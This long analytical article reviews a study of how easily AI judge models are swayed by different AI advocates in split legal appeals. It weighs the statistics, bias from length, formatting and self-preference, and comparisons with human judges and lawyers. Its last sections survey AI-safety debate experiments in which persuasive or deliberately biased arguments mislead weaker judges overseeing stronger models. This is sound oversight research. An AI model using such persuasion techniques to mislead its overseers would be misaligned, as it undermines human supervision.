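| DeepSeek, chat version | 68 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 60 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 59 | 54 |

The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though only GPT-4o's 68% win rate with DeepSeek as judge was significant by itself. Suttle and Lillis treat the match-ups as eight coin tosses and report a p-value of 0.0039, or one in 256. This p-value is one-sided, although theirs for the individual match-ups are two-sided. A two-sided test, which would also count the other version winning all eight, would double it to 0.0078.

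The eight results are also not independent. They come from the same 15 cases, and apart from two discarded trials, every judge's percentages fit the same split of 97 trials for GPT-4o and 103 for GPT-5.1. The four judges therefore probably read the same arguments in the same combinations, so a lucky assignment of sides would have helped the informed version with all four. If the judges always agreed, there would in effect be only two results, and the informed version would win both by luck one time in four.

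The summary probably helped GPT-4o, whose informed version won 61% of its trials across the four judges, compared with 54% for GPT-5.1's. Suttle and Lillis take GPT-4o's larger gain as a sign that the summary supplied legal content the weaker advocate lacked. They point out that GPT-4o's combined result is significant while GPT-5.1's is not, but the difference between the two results is not significant, even if every trial counts as independent (p ≈ 0.07).

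With these four judges, the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair won about 80% of the time. Reading the summary gave GPT-4o an advantage a little over a third as large. Part of this gain may have come from knowing the other side's arguments, which let the informed version answer them in advance.

### Differences between countries

Models have read far more American law than Irish law. In American cases, a judge model might therefore rely more on its own knowledge and be harder to persuade. But the advocates would also have more material to work with, which might make the judge easier to persuade, because there is more room for one advocate to raise a good point that the other misses. An advocate's writing style should matter about equally in every country, so Suttle and Lillis reasoned that higher persuadability in American cases would be evidence that legal content matters.

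American cases usually scored highest. On average, the stronger advocate won 67% of the time in American cases, 65% in English cases and 61% in Irish cases. Each judge set-up has two scores per country, one for each set of arguments, which gives 40 comparisons between any two countries. The Irish score was lower than the American in 34 and lower than the English in 32, and the English score was lower than the American in 28.

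Suttle and Lillis call this suggestive evidence and draw no strong conclusion from it. They found a significant difference between countries in only 13 of the 40 comparisons. Not all of these fit the expected order, because the test detects any difference in the advocates' win rates, regardless of which country's is higher. In four of the 13, from DeepSeek's chat version and Claude Haiku with reasoning off, the English cases scored highest.

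The biggest problem is that each country supplied only five cases. Assuming the same 15-point spread across cases as before, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of more than nine points, while the American and Irish averages differ by less than seven. Having 40 scores hardly helps, because they all come from the same cases.

The researchers drew the American cases at random from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, but took the five most recent split decisions from each of the English and Irish courts, so the groups may differ in subject as well as country. The judge models had probably seen more of the American judgments in training, but this should have made them harder to persuade in those cases.

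The advocates' style could also vary by country. Models are trained on more American legal briefs as well as more American law, so a strong advocate might be especially good at sounding like an American lawyer. Or the Irish summaries might favour one party more clearly, leaving the advocates less room to affect the result. Suttle and Lillis could test this last explanation by checking whether the judge models had fixed preferences for one party more often in the Irish cases.

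### What two law graduates preferred

If the stronger advocates make better legal arguments, people with legal training should notice. Suttle and Lillis hired two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party in the same case but came from different advocate models. The graduates chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Each advocate appeared in 90 pairs.

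The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which Suttle and Lillis report as a Cohen's kappa of 0.116. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 90 pairs, so the graduates reached ten of the 90 further agreements possible, or 11%. The published figure is slightly higher because the exact formula accounts for how often each graduate chose each option. Two coin tossers would miss 90 by ten or more about one time in six, so it isn't clear that the graduates shared any standard.

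Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. It won 66% of its comparisons when one graduate judged and 59% when the other did. But neither graduate rated GPT-4o lowest. It won 44% and 49%, while one graduate rated Gemini 3 Pro lowest (33%) and the other rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest (44%). Suttle and Lillis conclude that the judge models respond to some features of the arguments that the graduates did not consider important.

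This may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 90 comparisons per advocate, each rate has a standard error of about five points, and only 30 pairs compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. The tasks also differed. The graduates compared two arguments for the same party, whereas the judge models read opposing arguments and decided the case. A fairer test would give the judge models the same 180 pairs and the same question. If they consistently chose GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o where the graduates were divided, the models would clearly have different standards from the graduates.

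*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found a similar difference with debate speeches. Strong judge models rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters. One of the models, Qwen-72B, gave human speeches roughly 4, about the same as people did, but gave some weak machine-written speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. The legal judge models treated GPT-4o in a similar way.

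### How many arguments, and of what kind

Suttle and Lillis then looked for features of the arguments that might explain the results. They counted the separate arguments in each submission and sorted the first, last and main ones into four types, based on a classification by the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. The examples here are arguments an advocate might make in the Colorado case:

- **Text** arguments rely on the wording of the law, such as whether a treatment centre's letters count as soliciting business.
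- **Purpose** arguments rely on what the law is for, such as protecting the privacy of people accused of a crime.
- **Systemic** arguments rely on how a rule fits with the rest of the law, such as the constitutional right to free speech.
- **Precedent** arguments rely on earlier decisions, such as *Shapero*.

Two research assistants first labelled the arguments in 50 submissions. They agreed moderately well on argument types, with kappas between 0.42 and 0.49, but counted the same number of arguments in only one submission because one assistant divided the text more finely. Suttle chose between their answers to produce a reference set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled all 1,200 submissions.

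Claude's labels matched the reference set for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last arguments and 50% of main arguments. Claude labelled the main argument as purpose in 53% of all submissions, so if purpose was equally common in the reference set, always answering "purpose" would have worked just as well for main arguments. Suttle and Lillis reviewed some of the mismatches and found that both labels were usually reasonable, which makes Claude's errors more forgivable but also means that the categories are not very distinct.

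The table shows how the advocates differed, according to Claude's labels.

| Advocate | Arguments per submission | Mainly text | Mainly purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.3 | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5 | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 14% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.8 | 35% | 36% |

The number of arguments may have influenced some judges, but it can't explain why GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o, because they made almost the same number. The advocate that made more arguments won between 43% and 59% of the time, depending on the judge. All four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5 nano at its medium setting significantly favoured more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 at its low setting favoured fewer. Suttle and Lillis also estimated the effect of each additional argument, which was significant for 12 of the 20 set-ups. One more argument would raise a 50% chance of winning to about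 58% with the Qwen models and lower it to about 45% with Gemini 3 Pro.

The analysis of argument counts, as described, leaves out which advocate wrote each submission. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest arguments and Claude Sonnet the most, so a Gemini judge that favored Gemini's submissions, or disfavored Claude's, would seem to prefer fewer arguments even if the number had no effect on its decisions. Including the advocate in the analysis would help separate these effects. Claude also counted the arguments, and may have divided its own submissions more finely than the others.

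Using several types of argument made very little difference. Submissions that did so won at most 4% more often than expected, and the effect was significant for only three set-ups.

The type of the main argument mattered more. Across all the judges, if a submission based mainly on text had a 50% chance of winning, an otherwise similar one based on purpose would have had a 39% chance, and one based on precedent or the legal system about 44%.

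Suttle and Lillis warn against concluding that purpose arguments are unpersuasive, because an advocate's choice of argument depends on the case. Advocates will usually rely on the wording of the law if it supports their side. An advocate with no helpful wording or precedent may have only the law's purpose to argue from. The weak case then leads to both the purpose argument and the loss.

The same problem affects precedent. Submissions that opened with a precedent did better on average, probably because a party with a strong precedent has a strong case. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 at its medium setting sided with these submissions less often than with any others. Perhaps they were accurate enough on case law to detect when an advocate had misused or invented a precedent. Only 8% to 10% of submissions opened this way for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so a handful of cases could also explain the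 exceptions. Checking the citations would help determine which explanation is right.

Comparing submissions for the same party in the same case could separate the effect of the type of argument from that of the strength of the case. Assigning each advocate a type of argument at random would be better.

Suttle and Lillis see a hint that the type of argument has some effect of its own. GPT-5.1 used purpose arguments much less than the other advocates and also won the most. Weak cases can't explain this contrast, because all four advocates argued both sides of the same cases. But with only four advocates, anything unusual about GPT-5.1 will be associated with winning. The measured effect is also too small to explain much of its success. Even if the estimates for main arguments are entirely causal, GPT-5.1's mix of arguments would give it an advantage of only about three percentage points over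 GPT-4o, whereas the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair was 26 points above an even split. Labelling errors probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one, but they are unlikely to account for so large a difference.

### Length, layout and tone

Judge models might also respond to features of an argument that have nothing to do with law, such as its length. Suttle and Lillis set a maximum of 300 words but no minimum, and they do not report how long the arguments were. Some advocates may have written longer arguments than others.

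A length difference of that size could affect an AI judge's decision. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. After they accounted for which model wrote each answer, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. An answer that moves up one place beats one more of its seven rivals, which raises the share it beats by 14 percentage points. If the same relationship held for legal arguments, a 300-word submission would have an advantage of about 11 points over a 200-word one. But the longer medical answers may have ranked higher because they were better, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

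In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested length more directly with pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but no better. Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the longer version. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

This makes length an unlikely main cause of the legal results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sided with the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair 73% to 79% of the time, and length can't explain that if the model shares its predecessor's tendency to favor short answers. Judge models also differ in whether they favor longer text, yet they consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate. Length may still have raised some judges' scores.

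Layout is harder to rule out as an influence. Soumik also gave the five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. All except GPT-4o clearly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while these four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

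The advocates' prompt gave no instructions about layout. If GPT-5.1 used more headings and lists than GPT-4o, that could explain part of its lead and why the law graduates saw less difference between the two. Since the legal arguments are public, other researchers could count the words, remove the formatting and run the trials again.

The effect of tone is less predictable. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt their case.

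### Whether judges prefer their own writing

Three of the four advocates also served as judges, so some of their apparent persuadability might be a preference for their own arguments. Ansari and colleagues looked for this preference in medical answers by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. This removes the effect of quality because all the models are judging the same text. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

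The models did not know who had written the answers, and telling them slightly reduced the effect, so they seem to respond to familiar features of the writing rather than to a name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. In that study, ten models judged sets of story requirements that the judge or another model had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The models preferred their own selections only when they knew who had made them. The legal judge models did not know who had written the arguments either, but they could still respond to the style.

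The legal results suggest that persuadability did not come mainly from judges favouring their own company's models. Eight of the 20 judge set-ups used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, which had no models among the advocates. The stronger advocate won 64% of the time before these eight and 63% before the other 12. GPT-5.1 did not seem to favour itself strongly either. In the most unequal pair, almost certainly GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it sided with the stronger advocate less often than the average judge did. This comparison is less conclusive, though, because a general preference for OpenAI's style could have helped both advocates.

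Self-preference could still distort particular match-ups. A Claude judge that favored Claude's arguments would reduce GPT-5.1's lead over Claude but increase Claude's lead over GPT-4o, so its overall score could rise or fall. The published persuadability scores can't reveal this because they don't show which advocate was ahead. With the full data, researchers could check whether Claude Sonnet sided with Claude's arguments more often than the other judges did in the same trials.

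A taste shared by many models would fit the results better than a preference by each model for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by models. Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text, and any such preference is unlikely to exceed about four percentage points. The newer models that Ansari and colleagues tested may behave differently, or the type of text may matter.

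But the older models did agree with one another. All five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to those written by people, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. They chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time. Human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's only 29%. The legal judges' preference for GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o might partly reflect a similar shared preference for newer models' writing. It might equally reflect better legal reasoning, since a more capable model could both write and reason better.

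Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some role, but they can't say how large a role compared with style. Researchers could help answer this by having one model rewrite GPT-4o's and GPT-5.1's submissions in the same style, length and layout without changing their legal points. Any lead GPT-5.1 kept would come from the content of its arguments. Żatuchin cites a similar experiment by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, who found that rewriting two answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

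## How AI judges compare with human judges

Nobody has run the Maynooth and UCD experiment on human judges. If human judges sided with the better advocate 55% of the time, even the best AI judges would be worse than they are; at 80%, most of the AI judges would be better. Suttle acknowledges that we don't know which figure is closer to the truth, and that finding out would mean experimenting on judges. Suttle and Lillis add that most comparisons of people and models on persuasion have used paid survey respondents, who may be a poor guide to how a senior judge decides an appeal. Headlines that called AI judges "too persuadable" were therefore not based on a comparison with human judges.

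Two other kinds of research come close to comparing how advocacy affects AI and human judges. Some researchers gave models the same cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments, but varied things other than the advocacy. Others measured how much a party's lawyer matters in human courts.

### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran took their simulated appeal from an experiment with 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The materials came in four versions that differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

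GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent, and sympathy made no difference. The judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of the law students who had also taken part in the earlier research. Posner and Saran report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that they then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

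Only 31 human judges took part, about eight for each version, and each comparison was between groups of 15 or 16. Groups that small have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. The judges may therefore have given precedent some weight that the experiment was too small to detect.

The experiment may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the judges' results in 2016, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. If the model had learned those results, it still didn't imitate the judges.

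### Which state's law applies

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a choice-of-law problem, in which the judge has to decide which state's law governs a claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the claim comes from a passenger who was injured in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend.

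The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule is a fairly mechanical test, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard leaves more to judgment, such as which state has the closest connection to the dispute.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time. If the judges were choosing between two states' laws, that is about as well as they would have done by guessing. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, attributes some factual and legal errors to the judges and none to the AI.

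This result comes from a problem that has a correct answer, unlike the 15 split decisions. A model can apply a clear rule perfectly and still be unstable when the law leaves the question open, as the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's research were.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same formalism in a larger study. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case. When the models were told to follow one, they largely ignored the other. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them a little less rigid.

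Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than the humans'. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence of inconsistency, because variation among people includes disagreement between individuals, and no human judge in these studies was asked to decide the same case 20 times.

### Why resisting sympathy differs from resisting an advocate

These studies suggest that AI judges are less swayed by sympathy than human judges, but not that they are harder to sway in general. A defendant's likeable character is usually irrelevant to a point of law, so a judge can ignore it and still do everything the law requires. But a judge can't ignore the advocates' arguments, because considering them is part of the job.

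A formalist judge might even be easier for a skilled advocate to sway. GPT-4o's decision in the war crimes appeal changed with the precedent, and advocates supply precedents. If one side in a hard case presents a precedent as decisive and the other side answers badly, a judge who considers only the legal material has less reason to resist the argument than a judge with a strong sense of what would be fair.

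Katz and Zamir also found some evidence against this. Precedents had little effect on the models' decisions, whereas they did affect the human participants' decisions. But the cases set a rule against a sense of justice, and a precedent may add little where the rule is already clear. A model can also be unmoved by sympathy and still favour the better advocate. GPT-5.1, a close relative of the GPT-5 model that made no mistakes in the accident case, sided with the stronger advocate about 60% of the time in the Maynooth and UCD trials.

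Posner and Saran question whether the models' formalism makes them better judges. At the start of *Judge AI*, they ask whether following the law more accurately makes a judge better or worse, and conclude that the answer may depend more on legal philosophy than on progress in AI. In a later post, which Claude drafted from the paper and they lightly edited, they go further, arguing that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, the judges' departures from strict rules may be an essential part of judging. A judge may know from experience when following a precedent would be unjust.

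Posner asked the lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued that models learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind decisions.

This argument assumes that experience explains the difference between judges and students. Federal judges also differ from students in age and in how they were selected, and they can depart from precedent without the risk of failing an exam. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Even if judges do depart from rules for good reasons, they may not resist advocates well, because a willingness to look beyond the rule could give a good advocate more ways to persuade them.

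### How much the lawyer matters in human courts

A lawyer's effect is hard to measure because clients with strong cases may attract better lawyers, and rich clients can afford them. The best studies use courts that assign lawyers roughly at random.

From April 1993, the court clerk in Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. A judge appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005.

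Many defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment. Only 59% of those assigned a public defender still had one at their formal arraignment, an early court hearing, while 16% of the others had acquired one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as the clerk had assigned them, then scaled up the difference to account for the changes. For example, 26.2% of the defendants assigned private lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. Dividing this 6.7-point gap by the 44-point gap in actual representation gives an effect of about 15 points.

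After adjusting for the defendants' backgrounds and charges, they estimate that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%. It also reduced the chance of a murder conviction by 11 percentage points, from 56.5%. The murder conviction result is less secure because it was not statistically significant without the adjustments, and would not be significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. Public defenders made no clear difference to whether a defendant was found guilty of any charge.

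The public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs, with investigators. The private lawyers received a flat fee of $2,000 to prepare for a murder trial, however long they spent on it.

Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared people in San Francisco who were accused in the same case but had different types of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%.

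Other studies compare individual lawyers, which is closer to comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, used 11,866 felony cases that a Las Vegas public defender's office had assigned at random to 76 lawyers. They used clients' outcomes to rank the lawyers by ability. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of one at the 10th percentile.

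*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found a smaller gap for less serious offences in Travis County, Texas. The data covered 180 court-appointed lawyers and 20,895 charges, 53% of which were dismissed. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by six percentage points.

The two studies had different results on whether experienced lawyers are more effective. In Las Vegas, lawyers with ten years' experience obtained sentences 17% shorter than first-year lawyers did, while in Travis County the more effective lawyers tended to be less experienced. Neither study found that attending a better law school helped. A party who wanted to pay for a better lawyer might therefore have trouble identifying one.

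### Oral argument at the US Supreme Court

The criminal studies measure the effect of everything a lawyer does. The best-known evidence on the effect of argument alone comes from Justice Harry Blackmun's notes, in which he graded the lawyers who appeared before him at the US Supreme Court. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared these grades with the justices' final votes. SCOTUSblog's *The Influence of Oral Arguments* describes a related article by the same researchers, which used a random sample of 539 cases decided between 1970 and 1994.

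The probability that a justice will vote for a party "increases dramatically" if its lawyer argues better than the other side's, according to the abstract quoted in Washington Monthly.

These cases resemble the split decisions more closely than a murder trial does, because they are difficult appeals about points of law and the same judges heard both sides. But nobody assigned the lawyers at random, and a lawyer with the law on their side will find it easier to sound convincing. Johnson and colleagues accept this possibility in a footnote quoted in The Monkey Cage's *more on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (2012), but reply that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side is clearly stronger.

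That reply is weakened by the fact that a case can divide a court even when each judge finds one side clearly stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for example, consistently preferred one party in most of the 15 hard cases. Blackmun may similarly have given higher grades to arguments he already agreed with, although Johnson and colleagues found that his grades did not simply follow his ideology.

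### Why these effects can't be set beside p2

The 14-point gap in Las Vegas is hard to compare with the AI results, partly because the units differ. Abrams and Yoon changed the defendant's lawyer and left the prosecution as it was. Doubling pairwise persuadability (p2) gives the change in a party's chances when both sides' advocates are swapped.

A rough conversion is possible if each advocate adds a fixed amount to their own party's chances. Replacing only one party's advocate would then have half the effect of swapping both, which equals p2. On that assumption, 14 points would correspond to a p2 of 0.14, while the most unequal pair of AI advocates had an average p2 of 0.26. It would still be wrong to conclude that the AI judges are almost twice as persuadable, for several reasons:

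- **Other people decide many of the cases.** In Philadelphia, 38% of the defendants assigned public defenders pleaded guilty, compared with 28% of the rest. Abrams and Yoon also suspect that plea bargaining explains part of their gap. A lawyer who negotiates a good deal has persuaded a prosecutor.
- **Human lawyers can change the facts before the court.** They find witnesses, hire experts and advise clients on whether to go to trial. The AI advocates all worked from the same summary and could only write an argument.
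- **The range of skill may be different.** Nobody knows where GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would fall in a ranking of Las Vegas public defenders.
- **Most criminal cases are easier.** When the evidence is overwhelming, no lawyer makes much difference, which reduces the average effect. Mikdash and colleagues found that their results came mainly from cases with more legal ambiguity, and all 15 appeals were of that kind.

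Some of these differences make the human figure larger than the effect of argument alone, and others make it smaller, so it is not a reliable upper or lower limit on that effect. The human studies do establish that who represents a party matters a good deal in real courts, so a judge that gave both sides the same chance whoever argued for them would differ from existing courts.

### The experiment that would settle it

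A direct comparison would give human judges or senior lawyers the same 15 cases and the same arguments as an AI judge. The only change to the original design would be to vary which party came first.

People remember cases, so each participant could decide each one only once and contribute at most 15 trials, while a judge model can decide thousands. Starting with GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o would make sense, because a large gap between advocates is easiest to detect.

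Suppose the AI judge sides with GPT-5.1 72% of the time, which is typical of the large closed models for the most unequal pair. The number of decisions needed depends on how far the human rate differs from this. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

p and q are the two win rates, and n is the number of decisions needed on each side of the comparison. If the human win rate is 62%, n is about 340.

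The formula treats decisions as independent, but some participants will be easier to persuade than others. If their rates have a standard deviation of ten points, the design effect for 15 decisions each is about 1.7, which raises the total to roughly 580. The table includes the same adjustment for other differences and is based on 15 minutes per decision.

| Human win rate for GPT-5.1 | Difference from the AI judge | Human decisions needed | Participants | Hours of their time |
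|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 15 points | 265 | 18 | 65 |
| 62% | 10 points | 580 | 39 | 145 |
| 67% | 5 points | 2,250 | 150 | 560 |

A study that could detect a ten-point difference is feasible, since the earlier experiments recruited 31 and 61 federal judges, but it would take each participant nearly four hours. Suttle and Lillis expect the cost to be substantial and hope that future researchers will run such a study.

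American judges would also have to decide Irish appeals. If participants decided only the five cases from their own country, the study would need about 410 decisions from just over 80 people. But lawyers might recognise cases from their own country, especially the recent Irish Supreme Court decisions. Anyone who remembered the outcome would have to skip that case, and with so few cases the losses could be serious.

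As with the AI results, these totals support a conclusion only about the 15 cases. If the gap between human and AI judges has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, a 15-case study could reliably detect an average gap in hard cases generally only if it were about 11 points or more, however many judges took part. With 60 cases, that threshold would fall to between five and six points. The extra cases would be inexpensive to prepare and run on the AI judges, and each human participant could decide a different selection of the 60.

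Senior lawyers would be easier to recruit than judges, but they may not decide cases the same way. In the war crimes experiment, law students and judges responded to different things. Including even a small group of judges would show whether the senior lawyers decided similarly.

A low human score would be as ambiguous as a low model score. It might come from firm views, or from so much disagreement among the judges that the advocates have little consistent effect. Having some participants decide each case without reading the arguments would help to distinguish the two, because judges with firm views would tend to favour the same party with or without them.

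A third possibility is that people see little difference between these particular advocates. The two law graduates who compared the arguments did not rate GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges did. Human judges might therefore look independent only because the study used advocates whose differences mainly affect AI judges.

To test this, the researchers could add arguments by experienced barristers and by newly qualified lawyers, and give both sets to the human and AI judges. If the human judges strongly favoured the barristers and the AI judges strongly favoured GPT-5.1, both groups would be open to persuasion, but by different kinds of advocacy. A single score based on four AI advocates could not then show which group was easier to persuade.

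## Whether being persuaded makes decisions better or worse

Suttle told Legal Futures that an overly persuadable judge creates two risks. Its decisions could be less accurate and stable because they depend on the arguments it happens to hear, and they could be unfair because parties who can afford better advocates win more often. These problems can occur separately. An easily misled judge would still treat both parties alike if their advocates were always equally good, and a judge that favoured the richer party might still be right more often than one that ignored argument altogether.

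### What the scores imply about mistakes

Suttle and Lillis did not assess the quality of the decisions, because split decisions have no agreed right answer. But if each case has a right answer, even if nobody knows it, their scores imply a minimum error rate.

Let a be the chance that the party who should win does so with the better advocate, and b its chance with the worse one. Each situation occurs about half the time, so the judge's average error rate is:

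1 − (a + b) / 2

Since a can't be more than 1, the error rate is at least (a − b) / 2, which is the pairwise persuadability (p2). The most unequal pair had an average p2 of 0.26. On this assumption, the judge models decided at least about a quarter of those trials wrongly.

The least persuadable judge isn't necessarily the most accurate. A judge that decides by tossing a coin has a true p2 of zero but is wrong half the time. To find out whether hearing arguments improves decisions, researchers need questions with known answers.

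### Debates about questions with known answers

AI safety researchers have run many such experiments to learn whether people or weaker models can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a typical debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the researchers count how often a judge picks the right one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool confirmed whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. A single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, helped less, with human judges right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

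Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the version that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the added skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer. When judges heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate.

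These benefits depended heavily on the judge not having access to the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than the judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks of this kind, debate made the judge less accurate when it was the same model as the debaters. More persuasive debaters still tended to improve accuracy, but only slightly. These results are a closer comparison for the legal judge models than those from the story questions, because the legal judges read the same facts as the advocates and some were the same model as an advocate.

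*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when debate works. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker judge model decided whether each solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, raising a combined accuracy score by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

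A further exchange of replies made no measurable difference in these experiments. This suggests that the lack of rebuttals in the legal trials may not have mattered much, although rebuttals may matter more for legal arguments than for computer programs.

Results for human and AI judges have differed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific subjects. Roughly half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single adviser made almost no difference. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that 58% is better than guessing, but another group reached 63% after reading a debate, which is clearly above chance.

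The AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

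### When persuasive arguments mislead

Judges seem most at risk when they hear only one side. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also let a single adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for people talking to a model. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive to people already confident of the truth, but a judge in a hard case may not have that confidence.

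Having an opponent argue back reduces the effect of style but doesn't remove it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

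Liu and colleagues calculated this figure as half the difference between the results of rewriting one side and rewriting the other, so it is on the same scale as p2. A score of 0.086 is close to the lowest average for an AI judge in the legal trials. It doesn't measure how persuadable human judges are, because the participants were not lawyers and the task was different. It may also overstate the effect of style, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

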